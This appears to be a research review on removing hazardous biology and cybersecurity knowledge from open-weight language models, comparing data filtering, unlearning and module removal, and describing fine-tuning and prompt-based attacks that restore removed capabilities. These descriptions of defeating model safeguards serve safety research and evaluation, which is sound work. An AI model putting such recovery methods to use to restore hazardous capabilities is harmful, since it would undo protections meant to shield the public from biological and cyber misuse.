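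The computation an attack needs also depends on the size of the model. A common estimate, which Shilov and colleagues use for pretraining, is six operations per parameter for every token. On that basis, their longest attack took about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the longest one in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, or 45 times as many. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, one processor could restore biology knowledge to the SGTM model in roughly 45 minutes and to the RMU model in about six. SGTM's sevenfold advantage comes from a model so small that both attacks would be too quick to deter anyone. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold in a model large enough to be dangerous.

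Results also depend on when fine-tuning stops, because most of a capability can return early even when full recovery takes a long time. A test score taken only at the end doesn't show this early recovery. Some skills begin to return after very little training. Proud and Fram recovered some ability to program in Perl with eight examples. The attacker's skill also matters, since a poorly chosen learning rate can make a weak defence look strong. Casper and colleagues note that results depend heavily on such settings, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure an attacker's effort.

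Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable, because every model faces the same attack. They suggest that, in small models, SGTM and GRAM resist adversarial fine-tuning about as well as data filtering and far better than the unlearning methods tested beside them. They do not show how REX compares with either, because Jin and colleagues started from models that were already trained, and neither SGTM nor GRAM is designed for such models. A fair comparison would require pretraining several versions of a mixture-of-experts model and fine-tuning all of them on the same hazardous text.

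## Whether missing information makes recovery slow

Data filtering and structural removal both depend on the premise that if a model's weights hold no information about a subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning rather than restore access to it, which should take a lot of text and computing. This is why Roland and colleagues treated a filtered model as the standard for GRAM to match. The main evidence for the premise comes from the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue mathematically that missing information cannot guarantee a slow recovery, and they re-tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

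### How the filter worked and what it cost

To build their keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document with two or more of them.

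The strict filter dropped every flagged document. For the milder filter, the researchers also trained a small classifier on about 198,000 documents. Most of their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of these as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats. The classifier readmitted a flagged document only if it estimated the probability of hazardous content at about 1% or less.

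Even a version of filtering that used the classifier throughout training added only 0.83% to the computing needed for one model. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total. The table gives their scores in per cent.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
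| WMDP biology, 868 questions that are hard to guess | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced general ability very little. The milder filter raised the average score, but most of the increase came from a single reading test. When the model evaluated each answer separately, the strict filter reduced its score to chance.

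A filtered model might also do badly because it has had less practice with biology questions in this format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the blocked keywords. Both models improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same and is most likely due to missing knowledge.

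### The long attack on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Each attack made two passes through the papers, covering 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all the weights and twice with LoRA adapters. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that redirects a model's hidden states on hazardous text. Earlier tests had ranked circuit breaking as the method most resistant to tampering.

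The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the models with circuit breaking, by more than tenfold according to O'Brien and colleagues. The 10,000 steps are the length of the attack, not a measured point at which the models' resistance failed.

They also fine-tuned the models for as long on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is strong evidence for part of the premise, since unrelated text can't supply knowledge that a model never learned.

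The evidence about deliberate attacks is less complete. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so it knew little biology to begin with. On the 868 harder questions, filtering lowered the score by only eight or nine points, which left little for an attack to recover. Filtering could remove much more knowledge from a leading model, so an attacker would have more to recover.

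O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could run thousands more training steps at little extra cost, but they think good training text may be harder to get. They estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Smaller advantages in other tests

Filtering gave much less protection in later tests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers, at the learning rate that worked fastest for it, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU.

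They also tried a finer filter, which replaced individual medical tokens with a blank and kept the rest of the document. A model trained this way needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. They estimate that the finer filter made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine, compared with about 30 times for the document filter. By this measure, the finer filter left a gap in knowledge more than 200 times as large as the document filter did, but filling it took only about nine times as much text.

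In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test after removing the most medical fifth of the training text. Their 113-million-parameter model caught up with a model trained on unfiltered text after training on about 130,000 tokens of biomedical papers. Recovery was no slower for their one-billion-parameter model, which needed only about 100,000 tokens even though its filter had removed roughly nine times as much text.

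These figures probably exaggerate how quickly medical knowledge returns. The models had trained on educational web pages, but the researchers measured recovery on scientific papers. A little fine-tuning on papers teaches a model how papers are written, and the unfiltered model used as the target had not been fine-tuned on them. Shilov and colleagues, who trained and tested their models on Wikipedia, needed at least 85 million tokens to bring filtered models up to the level of an unfiltered one. A model can also become good at predicting medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about medicine.

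How quickly a model learns missing material also depends on how closely the attacker's data resembles it. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on some of these viruses and tested it on others. It needed only 50 steps, or 0.72 processor-hours, to predict the sequences of close relatives of the fine-tuning viruses as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. For more distant relatives, its predictions improved partially in one virus family after 1,000 steps and did not improve significantly in another after 2,000.

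*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes from this and similar work that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

### The mutual-information argument

Rosati and colleagues use mutual information to measure what a model holds, the same quantity Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two hazardous documents enters a developer's dataset, and a filter removes that document before training. Nobody can learn the result of the toss from the trained weights, so the mutual information between the document and the weights is zero. If the developer had trained on the document and someone could tell from the weights which one it was, the mutual information would be one bit.

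Rosati and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function.
2. These settings hold the same information, because anyone can convert one into another and back again without losing anything.
3. They can still learn at different speeds, because each training update depends on the values of the weights as well as on the model's outputs.
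4. A guarantee that depends only on information must promise the same minimum recovery time for all of them. It therefore can't promise more than the fastest one takes.

Rosati and colleagues construct a model that can recover in one training step. It has a single weight, a, and outputs a·x, where x is either 1 or −1. The right answer is x itself. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. A guarantee that covers every model with zero information would have to cover this one, so it could establish only that recovery takes at least one step.

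In this artificial example, the input already contained everything the task needed, and the model only had to connect it to the output. A language model trained on filtered data may likewise have learned enough from permitted text to pick up a hazardous subject easily.

### A model with two weights

A slightly larger model shows how two settings can give the same output and learn at different speeds. It has two weights, u and v, and its output is u × v. The target is 1, and the loss is

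L = ½(uv − 1)²

With a step size of 0.01, each training step changes the weights by

u ← u − 0.01 · (uv − 1) · v

v ← v − 0.01 · (uv − 1) · u

The output is 0 at both (1, 0) and (10, 0). Starting from (1, 0), the first step leaves u at 1 and moves v to 0.01, so the output becomes 0.01. Starting from (10, 0), the larger u makes the update to v ten times as large, so the first step moves v to 0.1 and the output becomes exactly 10 × 0.1 = 1. The second model finishes learning in one step, while the first needs about 150 steps to reach 0.9.

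No test of the two models' outputs before training could have told them apart. However, the slow model would also reach the target in a single step if the step size were 1, so an attacker who tries several step sizes can remove the whole difference in this example. Changing the step size may not be enough in a large network, because one step size usually applies to billions of weights, and a value that suits some of them may be far too large for others.

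Information can also remain in a model without making recovery fast. In another of Rosati and colleagues' constructions, a single weight starts at 0 and trains with a step size of 0.1. Training once on a hazardous example, whose answer is either 1 or −1, moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1. Training on 20 harmless examples, whose answer is 0, then shrinks it to about 0.012 or −0.012. The weight keeps all the information about the hazardous answer, because its sign still reveals that answer with certainty. Yet retraining it until its loss is below 0.01 takes 19 steps, the same as for a weight that never trained on the hazardous example.

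Deeb and Roger's retraining test can therefore show that information remains in a model, but not how quickly a model without that information would learn it.

### The re-test of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote their weights, without changing their outputs, so that the filtered model would learn faster and the unfiltered one more slowly. They then fine-tuned the original and rewritten versions on 1,172 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates, and kept 100 questions for testing. They ran each version with three random orderings of the training questions. The table gives average accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent.

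| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage. The rewritten model also reached 60% accuracy after about 125 updates, the same as the unfiltered model, while the original filtered model took 150. The rewritten unfiltered model took about 225, so it learned more slowly than the filtered model even though its developers had filtered nothing out.

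In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", where parameterization means the particular set of weights that expresses a function. Their results show that one fine-tuning comparison can't establish how much of a model's resistance comes from missing knowledge, but they don't justify dismissing all of the resistance as an artifact.

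The held-out questions are the better measure, because a model can do well on the training questions partly by memorizing the answers. After fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 14.7 points below the unfiltered one on the held-out questions, and rewriting its weights cut this gap to 6 points. Both the improvement and the remaining gap are uncertain because there were only 100 questions.

The comparison was also uneven, since Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. They would need to compare the fastest version of each to find out how much of the difference filtering causes. They also used one fixed learning rate for every model. The two-weight example shows that a better learning rate can sometimes have the same effect as rewriting the weights, so part of the original gap might come from a setting that happened to suit the unfiltered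 model.

Finally, training on exam questions is quite different from training on papers. A model could improve on the held-out questions by learning how the test works. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set, slightly more than the 45.3% that the original filtered model scored on the held-out questions even after fine-tuning. Some questions also repeat facts from others, so a model could improve by seeing the same fact in training. Running the 10,000-step attack from *Deep Ignorance* on a filtered model with rewritten weights would test the original result more directly, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

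A smaller experiment partly answers the objection about learning rates. Rosati and colleagues made a very small language model, BERT-Tiny, unlearn two categories of news, then retrained it with and without rewriting its weights. They tried three learning rates on each version and kept the best result for each. Rewriting cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. This was a single run, and both versions did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

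Nobody appears to have published a direct reply since the paper came out in October 2026, and researchers still cite the original finding in support of filtering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, presents the finding as evidence that filtered models withstand malicious fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi describe filtering as considerably more durable than unlearning.

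### What missing information can and cannot guarantee

The theorem rules out a guarantee of slow recovery based on mutual information alone. It does not show that filtered models generally recover quickly. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe the result as "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". Filtering could still make recovery slow for every practical attack on a particular model. To prove this, a developer would need to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each step, and nobody has done this for a large language model.

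The same limit applies to structural removal. Deleting a module removes whatever information was only in that module, but it doesn't determine how quickly the remaining weights can learn. SGTM and GRAM matched filtering in fine-tuning tests, but those tests covered only particular attacks. For a reliable comparison, evaluators should tune the attack separately for each model and report which weights it trained, with what algorithm and settings.

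If a model's weights contain no information about an arbitrary fact, such as a measurement that nobody could work out from other knowledge, the model can only guess at it before retraining. However quickly the model learns, an attacker still has to find the fact and put it in the training data. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that obtaining the text may be the real obstacle, at least for knowledge that is hard to find. Missing information offers less protection when the knowledge is in published papers, which they used in their own attack.

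Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment suggests that developers can slow recovery without leaving out any more data. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, their method takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The one-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of biomedical papers to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered text. The method only tripled the tokens needed for the smallest model, so its advantage grew with model size.

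Missing information does not easily explain this. The filtered model never trained on the removed documents, while the more resistant one trained against some of them and so probably holds more information about them. The extra resistance must come from how that training arranged the weights. Rewriting the weights might therefore weaken the resistance, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test this. Even without rewriting, the 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and every model in the experiment caught up with the unfiltered one before the attack ended.

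## What removal costs in useful skills, and what it cannot stop

A removal that survives retraining may still delete too much useful knowledge. A developer that removes hazardous virology has to decide how much of the surrounding subject it is willing to lose. Removal also affects only what the model has stored in its weights, and users can give the model the missing information in other ways.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

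An overall test score can understate how much a model loses in particular subjects. When Jin and colleagues used REX to remove hazardous biology from Intern-S2, its MMLU score fell from 85.0% to 81.0%. Its accuracy fell by 20.5 points on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, but by only 1.2 points on everything else. Those ten subjects make up 15% of the questions and accounted for 75% of the fall in the overall score. In the other two models, they accounted for 57–58%.

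The table shows accuracy in per cent. For cybersecurity, the neighbouring subjects are the four computer science subjects. The post-training column shows results for models that Jin and colleagues trained with the removable experts attached, then tested with those experts removed.

| Model and removed subject | Neighbouring subjects, original | After removal | After post-training | Other subjects, original | After removal |
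|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |

Removing cybersecurity capabilities lowered the models' computer science scores by 15 to 23 points. Computer science subjects make up only 3% of MMLU, so the loss barely showed in the overall score, which fell by less than 2.5 points.

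Some of the loss in biology may be intended. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology section out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. Jin and colleagues give only a combined score for their ten subjects, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from subjects with no obvious hazard.

The RMU cleanup without deletion did far less damage. On Intern-S2, the RMU-only model scored 85.8% on the ten subjects, almost 18 points above the REX model, although their WMDP biology scores were less than four points apart. Jin and colleagues think this is because RMU alone suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge, while excision removes both. Later results support this interpretation, as ordinary post-training brought the RMU-only model back to 81.0% on WMDP biology but the excised model only to 64.6%.

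For most users, though, the same results mean the model is worse, because it gets questions on biology and health wrong nearly three times as often as the original did. Both interpretations can be true, since the knowledge that is hard to restore may also be knowledge that users miss.

The deletion may not be the main cause of the loss. Intern-S2's MMLU score had already fallen to 83.2% after the relocation training, before Jin and colleagues deleted anything. The deletion lowered it by about one more point and the cleanup by another 1.3. They reported scores by subject only for the finished models, so the published results don't show which stage lowered the biology scores. On Gemma 4, ordinary RMU lowered the score on the ten subjects to 60.4% without deleting any experts, about as low as REX did.

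Post-training restored some of the lost skills, but in biology it also brought back hazardous knowledge. Scores on the ten subjects regained 6 to 9 points, while WMDP biology scores rose by 8 to 25. The cybersecurity results were more encouraging, as computer science scores rose by 5 to 12 points and WMDP scores changed by between −1 and +5. The training data left out the life sciences but may well have included computing, which would have helped the harmless subjects recover.

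### Removing the ability to program in Perl

Proud and Fram tested whether a developer could remove one programming language from a model while keeping similar ones. They edited Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, to remove its ability to write Perl, a scripting language. They measured this ability by running four programs the model wrote for each of 33 problems. To limit side effects, they required that the share of working programs fall by less than 10 percentage points in both Python and Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, and that the loss on general text rise by less than 0.05.

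In one closely watched run, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers. The share of Perl programs that worked fell slowly from 93.9% before the edit to 45.5% by step 367, then dropped to 11.4% by step 373. The loss was even more abrupt with RepNoise, which pushes hidden states towards random noise. In all eight runs, the share of Perl performance lost jumped in a single step from 55–64% to 76–93%. At later checkpoints, Bash performance had fallen by 20 to 25 points.

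A program fails if any essential part of it is wrong, which may help to explain the sudden drop. If a model gets each of a program's 100 essential parts right 99.5% of the time, about 61% of its programs will work. At 98% accuracy, only about 13% will. This can't be the whole explanation, because negative preference optimisation reduced the probability of correct Perl code by about as much as RepNoise had when performance dropped suddenly, yet the model lost only 8–15% of its performance. A developer therefore has to run the model's programs to know how much of the skill is left.

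The collapse makes it hard to know when to stop the edit. Proud and Fram tried to stop the all-layer edit at the right moment in five new runs, and in three of them Bash passed its damage limit before Perl reached the target. They then added Bash to the retain set and ran the edit five more times, and Bash passed its limit first in all five. They ran the two groups of runs separately, so the results don't show that adding Bash made things worse, but the addition evidently didn't solve the problem.

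Editing a single layer disrupted the model much less. Its Perl performance declined smoothly, and its failed programs still looked like Perl, whereas in early trials some wider edits soon produced empty or cut-off answers. Proud and Fram compared six choices of layers, from one layer to all 36, with five runs each. They counted a run as clean if the model lost at least 56% of its Perl performance and stayed within every limit on side effects. All five single-layer runs were clean, and no other choice had more than two clean runs.

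Retraining on eight examples was enough for each of the five clean models to regain at least half of the performance it had lost.

The clean runs were only a modest success even before the retraining. A model could keep 44% of its Perl performance and still count as clean, which would be far too much for a hazardous skill. Proud and Fram also chose the layer and the stopping points after seeing results, so a developer working on a new skill might do worse. The six choices differed in the number and position of the layers and in the strength of the edit, so the number of layers may not be what mattered.

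### Selectivity and durability

Only the single-layer edits were selective, and their effects did not last. The Perl experiment has recovery results only for those edits, so it doesn't show whether the broader damage from all-layer edits would have lasted longer.

The results from Jin and colleagues suggest that removal may survive post-training better when it also damages neighbouring subjects. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary RMU lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, and 13% and 3% of the biology removal survived, respectively. On Gemma 4, where RMU cut the neighbouring subjects by 21 points, 36% survived. REX damaged the neighbouring subjects in all three models, and 35–51% of its removal survived. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

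A plausible reason is that the model stores hazardous and ordinary biology in many of the same parameters. To prevent recovery, the developer has to damage those parameters, which also makes the model worse at the harmless subjects that depend on them.

The trade-off may be much weaker for knowledge that a model never learned. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter reduced the model's knowledge of related sciences far more than the weak one did, but the strictly filtered model took hardly any longer to relearn biology. However, they targeted all of biology, and hazardous virology may be harder to separate from the rest of the subject.

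### Knowledge and skills

Virology and hacking are both on developers' lists of hazardous capabilities, but models probably acquire them in different ways. Much of virology consists of specific facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for such knowledge because it is precise and comes from few sources. They contrast this knowledge with propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour.

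Finding flaws in software combines reading code, tracing how data moves through it and testing guesses. Programmers use the same abilities to fix their own bugs, and a model can learn most of them from ordinary code. Removing documents about hacking from the training data would deprive the model of the names and details of known attacks, but it might still detect that a program mishandles its input. The skill seems to depend largely on general ability, which would also explain why extra hacking practice improved OpenAI's gpt-oss so little.

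Nearly all the evidence on removing hazardous subjects is about knowledge rather than skills. Jin and colleagues measured the removal of cybersecurity only with WMDP questions, and none of their general tests involved writing code. It is therefore unknown whether the restricted variants could still find software flaws or had become worse at ordinary programming.

Roland and colleagues examined individual tokens in the GRAM experiments and found that switching off a module mostly hurt predictions of a small set of specialised terms. This would be expected if the modules held vocabulary and facts. It is little evidence of whether a model without its cybersecurity module could still break into a computer.

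Researchers have tested removing skills mainly on harmless stand-ins, such as arithmetic and Perl. Proud and Fram found facts easier to remove. When they removed facts about film directors from the same model, all six choices of layers gave a clean result in at least two of five runs, although the stopping rules were different.

Attacks in biology or cybersecurity require many steps in sequence, so Proud and Fram also propose that a developer could try to disrupt the model's ability to get from one step to the next, while leaving its knowledge of individual facts intact. They plan to test this approach. Ordinary laboratory work and programming also require long sequences of steps, so it isn't clear that the model would keep those harmless skills.

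### Information from outside the weights

Even if a developer removed a subject perfectly, a user could put the missing material in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a model that knows six simple features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer makes the model forget tigers, but it can't remove "striped" as well, because the model needs that to recognise zebras. If a user then explains in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

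M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after the removal, and x is a question on the removed subject.

The argument applies equally to a model that never trained on the subject, so a better removal method would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, which they can enforce only on a hosted model. Deleting the underlying features instead would ruin the model's knowledge of zebras, much as REX lowered scores in ordinary biology.

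However, a novice who lacks the hazardous knowledge can't type it into a prompt, so the problem is more serious when a search tool or another model supplies it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Fine-tuning them with circuit breaking made them much worse at using it. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

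O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find and read the papers directly, so the model would add little. That is true of these questions, which anyone with the abstract could answer. The argument is less convincing for a project that requires finding dozens of papers, understanding them and combining their methods. A model could save a novice much of that work, and a test with one abstract per question doesn't measure how much.

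A company that hosts its model could use this weakness to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The same weights would then serve all users without removable modules, as long as the missing capability consists of information the model can look up.

If another open-weight model still has the hazardous knowledge, users can also ask it for the missing facts and paste them into the restricted variant's prompt, or use the other model for the whole task.

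### Working out what is missing

A model that reasons well might be able to derive the removed knowledge from what remains, without outside help. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. They made a model unlearn one algorithm at a time by rewarding it for readable answers that revealed nothing about that algorithm. Then they gave it programming problems with a time limit set to suit the missing algorithm. The model could run its code, and after each failed submission a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each level of help.

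The three models had between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of them. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the easier group but none of the six hardest. In one successful trial, a model reached something close to Dijkstra's algorithm after 11 rounds of attempts and corrections.

Outside help made recovery much easier. With a step-by-step explanation in the prompt, both models trained to reason at length solved problems for all 20 algorithms at least once. Gemma 4, the largest of the three, never rediscovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying grids of numbers, but it succeeded in 88% of trials when the prompt explained the method. Comments from a stronger model helped less, raising one model's average success rate from 30% to 37% without increasing the number of algorithms it recovered.

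The nine failures are weak evidence that models can't work out removed knowledge by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit, because unlearning may have left traces that made rediscovery easier. But unlearning may also have made the models avoid the right idea. When the researchers only prevented models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing any weights, the average success rate fell by 23 points. The models were also small, and much stronger reasoning models now exist, so the results don't establish an upper limit on what a model could work out.

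Algorithms are also unusually easy to rediscover, because a model can work one out by reasoning alone and check it immediately by running the code. It can't do that with a laboratory method, which someone has to test with real materials, or with a measurement that nobody could predict from theory. Reasoning is therefore more likely to restore a model's removed cybersecurity skills than its detailed knowledge of a particular biological virus.

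The blog post on GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues includes two replies to the worry that models will re-derive or look up what they lack. The first is that the developer of a closed model can monitor what the model reads and intervene before it gives dangerous instructions. Such monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public. The second is that removal still makes misuse take more computation, because the model may have to process millions of tokens of virology text before it can work out an answer. This also applies to a published model, but a user who has the text could fine-tune the model on it and do most of that processing only once.

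## What the evidence means for releasing weights

Researchers have mostly tested restricted variants against small attacks, so nobody knows how well one would withstand an attacker with a million dollars to spend. A developer with a new model still has to decide whether to publish the full model, publish a restricted variant, host the model on its own servers, widen access in stages, or withhold the model, and each option requires different evidence.

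### What each choice requires

A developer can reasonably publish the full model if it stays below the danger threshold even after the developer retrains it to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, sets a similar standard for unrestricted release, requiring that the risk be acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that other people might make from it. A model that meets this standard doesn't need a restricted variant, and removing a subject from it would deprive users of some knowledge for little gain in safety.

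Before releasing a restricted variant, a developer should run the worst-case test on the exact file it will release, at several budgets, and report each score. It should test practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, and check whether standard post-training restores the capability. It should also report separate scores for neighbouring subjects so that users know what they are losing. If it has deleted a component, it needs a plan to keep that component secure. No developer appears to have published all of this for a single model.

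A developer that relies on refusal training or ordinary unlearning should assume the published model still has the full hazardous capability. A developer that uses SGTM, GRAM or REX would have to run strong attacks itself to check whether the capability is gone, because researchers have not yet tried such attacks on large models made with any of these methods.

For a hosted model, the main evidence concerns the service around it, such as whether users can get past the filters and whether the company notices when they try. Fine-tuning matters only if the company offers it to customers or somebody steals the weights. The company can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide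 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Staged release gives a small group access first and widens access as evidence comes in. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders as possible stages, and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

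A release stage is useful only if its results could change the next decision. Months of ordinary hosted use would show how people misuse the model through prompts, but would provide little evidence of what they could do by retraining it. Hosted fine-tuning would be more informative because the company could see which hazardous capabilities customers restore, deliberately or by accident.

Releasing a model in stages also gives defenders time to prepare, which probably helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company with three months' early access could find and fix many of the flaws in its own software, but three months is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

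Withholding a model makes sense if it would be too dangerous even on the developer's own servers, or if the developer has not yet been able to test it properly. The developer should say what result would change its mind. Otherwise a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Current policies

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a policy on when it will release weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek approves models for download and for its hosted service separately, so a model cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek also tests every candidate for download without its hosted service's filters, because those filters don't come with the weights.

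DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading hosted models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with a modest overall ranking can therefore still fall into the top tier for biology.

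| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading hosted models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading hosted models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

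At L2, DeepSeek prefers measures that keep working after release and considers releasing the model in stages, according to 程's report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Data filtering and structural removal fit this preference better than measures that depend on a hosted service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The last two options would allow DeepSeek to release a restricted variant.

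However, testing a model without hosted filters is different from testing it after adversarial fine-tuning. If DeepSeek assigned tiers based on models' scores before any retraining, removing a capability could move a model from L3 to L1 even if a little fine-tuning would restore the capability.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek's model cards will name the risks it evaluated and give its reasons for publishing. The policy's status is also uncertain, because it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

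Two other Chinese companies have already made something like restricted variants by filtering their training data. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim concerns marginal risk, so it allows the company to publish a model that is very good at hacking if another model is already better.

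In November, Tencent limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems but trained the model to find software flaws and help fix them. Tencent's own testers found no sign of increased risk, and the company promised to release a safety report when it publishes the weights.

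Defenders and attackers both begin by finding a flaw, so a model that can find flaws for a defender already has a large part of what an attacker needs, and it could learn some of the rest from ordinary code. Tencent's report would be much more informative if it included results from retraining Hy4 on the material the company left out.

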